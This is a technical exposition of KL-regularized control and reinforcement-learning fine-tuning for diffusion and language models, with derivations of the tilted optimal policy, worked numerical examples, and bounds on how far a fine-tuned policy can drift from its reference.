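In Kappen's problem β equals kν. If the designer fixes the control cost k and the noise shrinks, β shrinks with it. The Brownian example, with k = 0.5 and a = 1, shows the effect:

| Noise variance ν | β | Optimal push | Control cost | KL divergence (nats) | Samples, by the exp(KL) rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ |
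| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

As the noise ν goes to zero with k fixed, the optimal push and its cost stay the same, but the KL divergence goes to infinity because even a small push becomes easy to distinguish from the weaker noise. With no noise at all, a steered path has probability zero under the passive dynamics, so Girsanov's theorem no longer applies and unsteered samples carry no information about the steered system. The control problem still has a solution. Kappen shows that the lowest-cost path comes to dominate the average over paths, and deterministic control theory can find that path. If β stays fixed instead, k = β/ν goes to infinity and control becomes prohibitively costly.

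Noise also changes which action is best. In Kappen's example, a particle can aim for either of two narrow gaps, at +1 and −1. While the time left exceeds 1/ν, the best policy steers towards the midpoint between them and delays the choice, since noise may carry the particle towards one gap without any control effort. Once less time remains, the policy commits to one gap. It commits earlier when there is less noise, and immediately when there is none.

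Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found the same singularity in practice. They trained simulated robots with a KL penalty towards a Gaussian reference policy, which a neural network had learned from expert demonstrations. Away from the demonstrations, the network's variance fell almost to zero. The gradient of the penalty grows as one over that variance, so training became slow and unstable. Setting a minimum variance would limit the gradient, but the penalty would still pull the robot towards poor actions in states the experts never visited. They got better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data.

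### Fine-tuning diffusion models

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network called the score function sets the mean of the next image, and the sampler adds a little Gaussian noise. With a reward added for the finished image, this is nearly Kappen's system, and the pretrained model is the passive dynamics.

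In *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) treat the new score function as the control. They show that the KL divergence at each step is a constant times the squared distance between the new and pretrained scores, a finite-step version of the Girsanov formula. The constant is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so the penalty makes sense only for samplers that add noise. They also prove that a policy-iteration algorithm converges to the best control and that its error shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The proof assumes a known reward and a sufficiently large β, so it covers only fine-tuning with a strong penalty.

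Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, start from Todorov's formulation. With finite steps, the optimal next-step distribution is a Gaussian tilted by exp(value/β), which is generally not Gaussian and takes a lot of computation to sample. They instead train an ordinary diffusion process to produce the same distribution of finished images. They also let the controller change the distribution of the initial noise, because if that distribution stays fixed, each starting point has its own normalising constant and the finished images don't follow the tilted distribution exactly.

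The theory suggests keeping the pretrained network frozen and adding a small network that supplies the correction. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested this design on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and found that it improved preference win rates over the pretrained model. It also gave a better trade-off between quality and efficiency than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs access to the model's internals.

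### Steering a language model's pre-logits

Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by a small amount. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...*, instead change the pre-logits, the vectors that the last layer of a language model turns into token scores. Their method, AISP, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds Gaussian noise to the pre-logits at every position. The model then picks the highest-scoring token. AISP generates 32 responses this way, scores them with a reward model, and moves the mean of the noise towards the values that scored well. After 32 rounds, it returns the best of the 1,024 responses.

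Kanai's team compared AISP with best-of-n sampling, which draws 1,024 ordinary responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. AISP had the higher average reward in all twelve combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, by margins from 0.02 to about 1 point (−1.39 against −2.38). When GPT-4 judged pairs of responses, AISP won nine of the twelve cases, tied two and narrowly lost one, so part of the extra reward didn't correspond to better answers. With 512 responses instead of 1,024, AISP had the higher reward in only seven cases. On the programming test HumanEval, AISP solved 41.4% of problems and best-of-n solved 34.1%.

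The team also measured how far the steered model moved from the base model, using one response to each of 100 prompts:

| α | β | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | −2.15 | 140.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.3 | −2.13 | 90.6 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | −2.12 | 19.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | −2.75 | 18.9 |
| 0.99 | 10 | −3.37 | 2.98 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced the divergence by more than 120 nats without lowering reward. AISP measures its penalty from α times the current mean instead of from zero, so when α is near 1, the reference point follows the policy and the penalty almost disappears. Kanai's team used an α of at least 0.999 in every setting chosen for the main comparison, so those results come from a search with very little regularization. Even with a full penalty, the reference policy would be the base model picking its top token under zero-mean noise, which differs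 slightly from its ordinary sampling.

By the exp(KL) rule, reweighting the base model's outputs to reach a distribution 19 nats away would take about 180 million samples. AISP got that far with 1,024 because it moved its sampling distribution after every round, so each round had to cover only a small part of the distance. The exact theory no longer describes the result, however, because AISP searches only among Gaussians of fixed width and isn't guaranteed to find the best one with 32 samples a round.

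## Text generation as a linearly solvable problem

Kanai's team steered hidden vectors because path-integral control requires continuous quantities. Todorov's discrete theory does not, and a model that writes plain text meets its conditions exactly, which few physical systems do. The model no longer meets those conditions once something outside it, such as a user or a web search, can respond in more than one way.

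### Prefixes as states

A state is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token written so far. The other terms translate as follows:

| Control theory | Text generation |
|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | The reference policy's next-token probabilities |
| Controlled dynamics | The trained policy's next-token probabilities |
| Control cost | KL divergence between the two at each prefix |
| Terminal state | A finished output |
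| Final cost | −reward/β |
| Desirability at the end | exp(reward/β) |

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn et al., 2025) sets out the same decision process, in which the model receives the reward when it writes its end token or reaches the maximum length. A separate reward for each token would also fit the linearly solvable form, because the old prefix and the new token together determine the next prefix, so the reward can count as part of that next state's cost. Since outputs have a maximum length, the problem doesn't need a discount factor, which would break the linearity.

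Unlike a drone in gusty wind, a language model is free to choose any distribution over its next states. Adding a token to a prefix gives exactly one new prefix, and different tokens give different prefixes, so a distribution over tokens is already a distribution over next states. All the randomness in the text comes from sampling the model's own probabilities. (A real network shares its weights across prefixes and can't set each distribution separately, so the exact optimum may be out of its reach.)

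Text is simpler than most control problems in that a prefix can only grow, so the states form a tree and no path returns to an earlier state. Finding z for the walker on four squares required simultaneous equations, but here we can work backwards from the finished outputs. But with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, so practical methods have to learn z approximately or do without it.

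### Deriving the tilted policy

Write sw for the prefix s followed by the token w. A finished output y has desirability exp(r(x, y)/β). For every shorter prefix, Todorov's linear equation becomes

z(s) = Σ ρ(w|s) · z(sw)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. As in the general theory, z(s) is therefore an average over unsteered paths, here the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might complete s. The best next-token distribution is

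π*(w|s) = ρ(w|s) · z(sw) / z(s)

so a token becomes likelier if it raises z and less likely if it lowers z.

To get the probability of a whole output, multiply this rule over its tokens. Each intermediate z appears twice, once in a numerator when the model reaches the prefix and once in a denominator when it leaves. These cancel, and only the first and last remain:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / z(x)

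Choosing tokens one at a time with the correct z gives the tilted policy, which is the same distribution obtained by reweighting all finished outputs at once.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, reach the same formula without going through tokens. Rearranging it gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log z(x). If we put this into the regularized objective for a single prompt, the terms in ρ cancel:

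J(π) = β log z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum, whichever algorithm a developer uses. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also derived this identity in *Soft Policy Optimization*. They hadn't found it in the literature on KL-regularized reinforcement learning, although it is a basic equation of approximate Bayesian inference.

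The next-token rule also assigns credit to individual tokens. Let V(s) = β log z(s), which is the optimal value at s. Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(w|s) / ρ(w|s) ) = V(sw) − V(s)

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of this that allows a reward at every token. A model trained only on the quality of whole answers thus contains a score for each token, equal to the change in value the token causes.

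They also prove that reward functions and optimal value functions correspond one to one, so every language model is optimal for some reward. For example, any policy π that gives every output some probability is the tilted policy for the reward β log(π/ρ). The tilted form alone therefore does not rule out any policy, and a limit on drift has to come from something known about the reward, such as its range.

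### A tree with two tokens

Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each of which is a or b. The reference policy starts with a 90% of the time. Its second token is b with probability 0.5 after a, and 0.2 after b. The output ab earns a reward of 1, bb earns 2, and the other two earn nothing. With β = 1, working backwards gives

z(a) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · e ≈ 1.86

z(b) = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · e² ≈ 2.28

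z(start) = 0.9 · 1.86 + 0.1 · 2.28 ≈ 1.90

Dividing each output's exp(reward) by 1.90 gives the factor by which its probability changes:

| Output | Reward | exp(reward) | Reference probability | Tilted probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | 45% | 23.7% | 0.53 |
| ab | 1 | 2.72 | 45% | 64.3% | 1.43 |
| ba | 0 | 1 | 8% | 4.2% | 0.53 |
| bb | 2 | 7.39 | 2% | 7.8% | 3.89 |

The expected reward rises from 0.49 to 0.80. The KL divergence is the average log ratio, which equals the expected reward minus log z(start), or 0.799 − 0.642 = 0.157 nats. The per-token calculation gives the same total:

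| Prefix | Next token is b (reference) | Next token is b (tilted) | KL at this prefix (nats) | Chance of reaching it (tilted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 10% | 12.0% | 0.002 | 100% |
| a | 50% | 73.1% | 0.111 | 88.0% |
| b | 20% | 64.9% | 0.474 | 12.0% |

Weighting each divergence by the chance of reaching its prefix gives 0.002 + 0.098 + 0.057 = 0.157.

The tilted policy starts with b more often than the reference does, even though starting with a would give a higher average reward (0.5 versus 0.4) if the reference policy wrote the second token. The reason is that the tilted policy writes the second token as well, and after b it can raise the chance of another b from 20% to 65%. After subtracting the KL penalty for the second token, starting with b is worth 0.82 and starting with a is worth 0.62. These values are the logarithms of z(b) and z(a).

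### The tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a manageable family of distributions for the closest one.

If a filter accepts each output drawn from the reference policy with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the output's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward, the accepted outputs follow the tilted policy exactly. In the two-token example, the filter always accepts bb, accepts ab 37% of the time and accepts each of the other two outputs 14% of the time. It accepts 26% of the outputs drawn, and 7.8% of the accepted ones are bb, as in the table.

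*Soft Policy Optimization* applies this idea to programming problems, with a reward of 0 for code that passes every test and −1 for code that fails. The factor exp(r/β) is then the probability that an output counts as a "success", and z(s) is the probability that the reference policy will succeed from prefix s. If the reference policy passes the tests 5% of the time and β is 0.1, the tilted policy passes 99.9% of the time. Every passing program becomes 20 times as likely, so their relative frequencies don't change. In theory, the optimum keeps every solution the reference policy can produce.

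Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating the choice of target distribution from the choice of algorithm used to approximate it. A developer can ban curse words, for instance, by changing only the target, so that every output with a curse has zero probability and all the others stay in proportion. The algorithm can change too. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL divergence instead of the usual reverse one, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results. Reward maximisation without any divergence term leads to distribution collapse. Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-regularised reinforcement learning succeeds because it approximates a target distribution, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for the problem.

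A good objection to this is that an agent that can identify the best action usually has no reason to choose at random. Someone who knows the shortest way through a maze gains nothing by sometimes taking the second shortest. If users want ten different answers, developers can reward variety directly, whereas a KL penalty favors whatever variety the reference policy happens to have. On this view, the penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from moving to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, and a better reward would make it unnecessary.

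Korbak's team would not want a model to produce only the best text even if the reward were perfect. They give two further reasons for tasks such as translation, where one good answer might be enough. A full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and a model's most likely output is often poor. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a task that needs only one answer calls for the output with the highest reward, which may not be the most likely one.

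Which view is right depends on how reliable the reward is. If the reward is exactly right, randomness lowers the reward the policy receives. In the two-token example, the tilted policy receives 0.80 when 2 is available. If the reward model makes mistakes, the reference policy may contain information that the reward lacks, and a posterior is a reasonable way to combine them.

The balance between the two depends on β. Halving β squares the evidence, and at β = 0.25 the same example produces bb 70% of the time. A Bayesian would set β according to how much they trust the reward, but developers usually tune it by experiment. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't yet explain why, as Bai and colleagues found, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

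### When tools and users reply at random

Many models now work in turns, writing some code or a question, receiving a reply, and continuing. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python. In each turn, the model takes an action a, consisting of a piece of reasoning and some code, and the environment returns an observation o, such as the code's output. The next state contains both a and o.

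The objective penalizes divergence from the reference model only on the model's own tokens. The environment replies to a given question with the same probabilities whichever policy wrote it, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a whole conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the KL divergence still splits into divergences at individual states.

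Some training code treats a tool's output as if the model had written it. The probabilities then no longer cancel, because the calculation uses each model's predictions of the tool's output. Xiong's team masks out the tool's tokens. Their full method, which also collects new comparisons during training, raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on MATH, a set of math problems, from 46.1% to 51.2%.

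With random replies, the optimal values satisfy two equations:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(o|s, a) · V(s, a, o)

V(s) = β log Σ ρ(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β )

The first averages over what the environment might reply, and the second over what the model might write. The best policy is still the reference policy tilted at each turn, in proportion to ρ(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β). But substituting z = exp(V/β) no longer gives a linear equation:

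z(s) = Σ ρ(a|s) · exp( Σ P(o|s, a) · log z(s, a, o) )

The equation takes an ordinary average of z over the model's choices, but it averages log z over the environment's replies, which amounts to a geometric mean of z. If each action has only one possible reply, the exponential and the logarithm cancel and the equation is linear again. This is true of most of Xiong's mathematics problems, where the code determines its own output, but not of a conversation with a person or another language model.

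### Why tilting whole conversations fails

Averaging z over the environment's replies as well keeps the equation linear, but it tilts whole conversations by exp(r/β), replies included. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) sets separate penalties for changing the policy and for changing the environment's probabilities. The Bellman equation becomes linear when the two penalties are equal, so the linear solution is optimal for a controller that can make favorable replies more likely at a penalty of β per nat. A real agent can't change the environment's probabilities, so the linear solution applies to it only when the environment is deterministic. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) likewise shows that control is equivalent to exact inference under deterministic dynamics, but to variational inference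 under random ones.

An agent that plans with the linear equation takes bad risks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent overweights unlikely but favourable events because it implicitly assumes it can influence them. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 once in a thousand tries and nothing otherwise has an average reward of 0.01, but with β = 1 the linear equation values it at log(0.999 + 0.001 · e¹⁰), or 3.14.

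The two-token tree shows the effect on a policy. Keep all the probabilities and rewards, but let a user write the second token. The model now controls only the first:

| How the model treats the user's reply | Value of starting with a | Value of starting with b | Chance of starting with b | Regularized objective achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (reference policy) | – | – | 10% | 0.4900 |
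| As chance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 9.1% | 0.4904 |
| As luck it can buy | 0.62 | 0.82 | 12.0% | 0.4860 |
| As luck that turns against it | 0.38 | 0.19 | 8.4% | 0.4901 |

Starting with b made sense when the model could follow it with another b. Now it is risky because the result depends on the user, and the optimistic policy does worse than the reference policy it was meant to improve. The last row shows the pessimistic counterpart in Bhole's framework, which is too cautious but does little harm here.

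Training can introduce the bias even if no one writes down the wrong equation. A developer might sample conversations from the reference policy, weight each by exp(r/β), and train the model to imitate the weighted set. Some of those conversations succeeded because of lucky replies, and the model learns to repeat whatever preceded those replies. In the example, it would start with b 12% of the time.

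In Bhole's terms, imitation minimises the KL divergence of the tilted conversations from the policy's conversations, which gives the optimistic policy. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, while holding the environment at its true probabilities, gives the correct policy. The economics survey recommends the same correction.

### Luck in the probability ratio

For plain text, the log ratios of the individual tokens sum to r/β − log z(x), because everything in between cancels. With random replies, the corresponding sum over the model's actions is

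β · Σ log( π*(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) = r − V(start) − luck

Here luck is the sum of V(s, a, o) − Q(s, a) over all the replies, where each difference is how far the value after a reply is above or below the value expected before it. Xiong and colleagues derive this extra term, which is zero when replies are deterministic.

The luck term matters for their training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse conversations that start from the same prompt. V(start) is the same for both conversations and cancels, but the luck term generally differs. For random environments, they suggest training a separate network to estimate the values and correcting for luck by sampling.

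Random responses from the environment also remove the guarantee on probability ratios. In plain text generation, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, where R is the width of the reward's range, but a conversation with random responses can exceed that limit. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 5 and β = 1, so the limit for plain text is e⁵ ≈ 148. An agent can guess, which earns nothing, or search, which the reference policy does 1% of the time. A search finds the answer 90% of the time and earns 5. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can give up, which earns nothing, or retry, which always succeeds. The reference policy retries after 1% of errors.

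The optimal policy searches 50% of the time and retries after 60% of errors. It raises the probability of a conversation with a search, an error and a retry from one in 100,000 under the reference model to 3%, a factor of about 3,000. The error cancels most of the gain from searching, so the policy tilts a second time, toward retrying, to recover it. In a longer task with more setbacks, each further tilt would multiply this factor again.

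Xiong's team shows that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual surprises. If a task has ten replies and each shifts the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, this limit is about 1.26 units of reward. Up to one conversation in ten may exceed it. At β = 0.1, a luck term of 1.26 would change a probability ratio by a factor of roughly 300,000.

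The average KL divergence is better behaved. Each surprise is a deviation from its own mean, so luck averages to zero over the policy's conversations. To bound the average, we need only compare the optimal policy with the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL cost, so its regularized objective is just its expected reward, and the optimal policy must do at least as well:

E_π*[r] − β · KL ≥ E_ρ[r]

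Rearranging gives

KL ≤ ( E_π*[r] − E_ρ[r] ) / β ≤ R/β

This argument holds regardless of how the environment replies. In the search example, the expected reward rises from 0.05 to 2.39, so the KL divergence can be at most 2.35 nats. The actual divergence is 1.71 nats, even though one kind of conversation has become 3,000 times as likely.

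## How far the exact optimum can lie from the reference

For plain text, the formula for the tilted policy also gives limits on how far that policy can move from the reference, and a developer can calculate them before training starts. These limits hold for each prompt separately, whereas a limit on the average could still allow large drift on a few prompts. They apply only to the exact optimum, so a further argument is needed for a policy that training has only brought close to it.

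### No output changes by more than a fixed factor

Fix a prompt. The probability ratio for an output y is

π*(y) / ρ(y) = exp( r(y)/β ) / z

where z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). An average lies between the smallest and largest of the values it averages. Since rewards span an interval of width R, those two values differ by a factor of at most exp(R/β). Therefore

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y) / ρ(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

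At R/β = 1, no output becomes more than 2.7 times as likely. At R/β = 10 the limit is a factor of 22,026, and at 20 it is 485 million, so the bound gives little protection when β is small compared with R.

The lower limit prevents the tilted policy from completely dropping any behaviour that the reference has. Other policies can drop a rare behaviour, such as refusing, and still have a small reverse KL from the reference. At R/β = 1, the tilted policy refuses at least 37% as often as the reference does, even if every refusal gets the lowest possible reward.

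A ratio comes close to the upper limit only if nearly all of the reference policy's outputs have the lowest reward, because z is then close to its minimum, and close to the lower limit only if nearly all of them have the highest. Both conditions can't hold for the same prompt, so the log ratios for any one prompt fit inside an interval of width R/β, rather than the 2R/β that the two limits alone would allow.

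### The two KL divergences add up to the reward gain over β

Taking logarithms of the ratio gives r/β − log z. Averaged over the tilted policy, this is the reverse KL divergence. Averaged over the reference policy, it is minus the forward KL divergence. Subtracting one average from the other removes log z:

KL(π* ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π*) = ( E_π*[r] − E_ρ[r] ) / β

Comparing the optimum with the reference policy already showed that the reverse KL is at most the reward gain divided by β. The identity shows that the difference between these two quantities is exactly the forward KL. In the two-token example, the gain of 0.309 is the sum of 0.157 nats of reverse KL and 0.152 nats of forward KL.

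The gain can't exceed R, so the R/β limit on the reverse KL also applies to the forward KL. Related methods have limits of the same form. For example, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) bounds the KL divergence of a decoding method by the maximum reward times a sum of inverse penalty weights.

### KL adds up the reward variance along the way

R/β is a generous limit when β is large. To get a better one, we can turn the reward on gradually. Let π_s be the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(s·r) and the total rescaled to 1. At s = 0 this is the reference, and at s = 1/β it is the tilted policy. Write K(s) for the log of the reference policy's average of exp(s·r). Its first derivative K′(s) is the mean reward under π_s, and its second derivative K″(s) is the variance of the reward under π_s. From the log ratio,

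KL(π_s ‖ ρ) = s·K′(s) − K(s)

When we differentiate this, the K′ terms cancel and only s·K″(s) remains. So

KL(π* ‖ ρ) = ∫ s · Var_s(r) ds, for s from 0 to 1/β

A quantity confined to an interval of width R has a variance of at most R²/4, which it reaches when half the probability sits at each end. Putting that into the integral gives

KL(π* ‖ ρ) ≤ R² / (8β²)

The forward KL has the same upper bound, because its integral differs only in having the weight 1/β − s instead of s. This variance bound is lower than R/β whenever R/β is below 8, and doubling β divides the variance bound by four.

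This question also arises in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing any individual's data. A standard tool there, the exponential mechanism, picks an output with probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Researchers compare its output distributions on two datasets that differ in one person's record. The usual analysis uses only the ratio bound and gives a constant of ½. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* points out that the log ratios fit inside an interval of width R/β, which improves the constant to ⅛.

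Even ⅛ is exact only in the limit of small R/β, as Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) note in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*. With η = R/β, the largest possible KL is

η/(e^η − 1) + log( (e^η − 1)/η ) − 1

*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) has the same formula. The worst case has two outcomes, which for a language model means a pass-or-fail reward. For large η the formula is close to η − log η − 1, so R/β is never quite reached, but any limit that holds for every reference policy must grow at least in proportion to R/β.

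### A ceiling that doesn't depend on β

Suppose the outputs with the highest reward have total probability p under the reference policy. They contribute p·exp(r_max/β) to z, so z is at least that large. The ratio for any output is then at most 1/p, and since KL is an average of log ratios,

KL(π* ‖ ρ) ≤ log(1/p)

Neither β nor R appears in the bound. As β goes to zero, the tilted policy becomes the reference policy restricted to its best outputs, and the bound becomes an equality.

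A pass/fail reward shows how the limits compare. Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and the reference policy passes 1% of the time. At β = 1, z is 0.99 + 0.01·e ≈ 1.017, so the tilted policy passes 2.7% of the time and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.0097 nats.

| β | Pass rate | KL (nats) | R²/(8β²) | R/β | log(1/p) | Largest KL for any reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
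| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0097 | 0.125 | 1 | 4.61 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.61 | 0.474 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 | 3.13 | 5 | 4.61 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 12.5 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.70 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 4.61 | 1,250 | 100 | 4.61 | 94.4 |

At β = 1, the variance bound is the tightest of the three simple bounds, but it is 13 times the actual KL. It uses a variance of ¼, while the actual variance rises only from 0.010 to 0.026 as passes become more common. The bound would be nearly exact if the reference policy passed about a third of the time. By β = 0.1, log(1/p) is the only useful bound, and the KL has almost reached it. R/β is the tightest bound only when it is above 8 and passes are rarer than one in 3,000.

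Most of the change happens as β falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which raises the pass rate from 7% to nearly 100%. Cutting β by a factor of five can therefore produce hardly any of this change or nearly all of it, depending on the starting value.

The log(1/p) ceiling works well for tests that many outputs can pass. If a reward model gives every output a slightly different score, the best output is a single string. If that string has 200 tokens and the reference gives each one a probability of ½, log(1/p) is 139 nats. We can instead count the outputs that are nearly the best. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's outputs score within δ of the maximum. The reference restricted to those outputs has a KL of log(1/p) and loses at most δ of reward. The tilted policy's regularized objective is at least as high, so its KL is at most log(1/p) + δ/β. If β = 0.1 and one output in 1,000 scores within 0.1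 of the maximum, the KL is at most about 7.9 nats.

### Limits on a named behaviour

Tilting multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. The odds of a behaviour, meaning its probability divided by the probability of its absence, rise most when every output with the behaviour has the highest reward and every other output has the lowest. Tilting can therefore multiply or divide the odds by at most exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. If the reference policy does something once in a million outputs, the tilted policy does it at most 2.2% of the time at R/β = 10, but could do it about half the time at R/β = 13.8.

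Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, works from the KL divergence instead. The probability of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2). The general version in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) says that the average of any score between 0 and B changes by at most B·√(KL/2), which covers things like a toxicity rating. Putting in the variance bound limits the change in probability to R/(4β). At R/β = 1 the two approaches give:

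| Reference policy's rate | Highest rate by the odds limit | Highest rate by Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 75% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 26% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 25% |

For common behaviours the two bounds nearly agree. For rare ones Pinsker's inequality is nearly useless, because it limits only the absolute change, and a small absolute change can make a rare behaviour thousands of times as common. It also gives no constraint once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. However, it applies to any policy with a measured KL divergence, with no assumptions about the reward or the training method.

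Both limits assume the worst about the reward. If the reward is known, the change can be computed exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that

π*(behaviour) − ρ(behaviour) = Cov( behaviour, exp(r/β) ) / z

where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's outputs and "behaviour" is 1 if an output shows it and 0 otherwise. The behaviour becomes more common if it goes along with high values of exp(r/β), which is a different condition from going along with high reward.

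In the two-token example, the tilted policy at β = 1 starts with b more often than the reference does, although outputs starting with b have a lower average reward. At β = 10, it starts with b less often than the reference, 9.9% of the time instead of 10%. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the single best output, bb. So a change measured at a high β can go in the opposite direction at a lower β.

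### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which Kanai's team compared with AISP, needs no training and has no β, but it also limits drift. It can return an output y only if y is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n·ρ(y). No output therefore becomes more than n times as likely as under ρ, and the KL is at most log n.

To get a sharper figure, replace each output by its rank u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. If no single output has much probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

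log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers reported log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.93 nats for n = 1,024, as the actual KL of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes that a prompt has finitely many possible outputs and that no two have the same reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, allows ties and infinitely many outputs, as long as the reward contains all the information about which policy produced an output. In practice, best-of-n must not favour some outputs over others with the same reward. The KL equals the bound if rewards are continuous and every output has a different reward.

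The formula is accurate when repeats among the n draws are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula fails when the model has only a few likely answers. With two equally likely outputs, the KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues also saw this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompts such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already very inaccurate at n of about 20.

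They also analyse a method that keeps drawing outputs until one reaches a reward threshold. This restricts the reference policy to outputs that reach the threshold, so the KL is again log(1/w), where w is the chance that a single draw reaches it.

Some methods soften best-of-n selection, so that the best of the n draws is the most likely to be picked but is not always picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on the KL divergence for this kind of selection and checks it on a uniform reference policy with rewards of at most 1. The bound matches the true KL when the pick is nearly random or nearly always the best draw, and is too high in between.

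One clear advantage of best-of-n over tilting is that its limits depend only on n. Multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect on best-of-n, but it moves the tilted policy as much as dividing β by 100 would. The limits hold even if the reward is badly wrong, but they can still allow harm when n is large. If n is 1,000, best-of-n can make an output up to 1,000 times as likely, so something harmful that the reference does once in 1,000 outputs could become common.

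### Rescaled rewards and repeated rounds

R has to be the width of the reward that the optimiser actually receives, and training code often rescales rewards first. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025) works out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* what this does to pass/fail rewards, leaving out GRPO's limit on the size of each update. If the latest policy passes with probability p, the gap between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to

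1 / √( p(1 − p) + ε )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gap is about 2 when p is one half and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. With ε = 0.00001, it can reach 316.

In the pass/fail example with β = 1 and p = 0.01, this raises R from 1 to 10, so the first round's optimum is 4.56 nats from the reference instead of 0.0097. A developer who took R = 1 from the description of the reward would expect almost no drift.

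GRPO then repeats the process, rescaling by the new policy's pass rate each time. In the version Mroueh analyses, the reference policy stays fixed. Each round's optimum is still the original reference with passing outputs made more likely and failing ones less likely, so the KL stays below log(1/p) for the original p, however many rounds there are. If the reference never passes, all its outputs have the same reward and the optimum is the reference itself. Mroueh saw something close to this after training a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems. The average pass rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely changed on questions the reference never solved.

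The result is different if each round starts by making the latest model the new reference. After one exactly solved round, the policy is proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). The second round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β )

So k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k. Measured from the original reference, the ratio bound weakens to exp(kR/β), the KL limit to kR/β, and the variance bound to k²R²/(8β²). If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the rewards, whose width is still at most kR.

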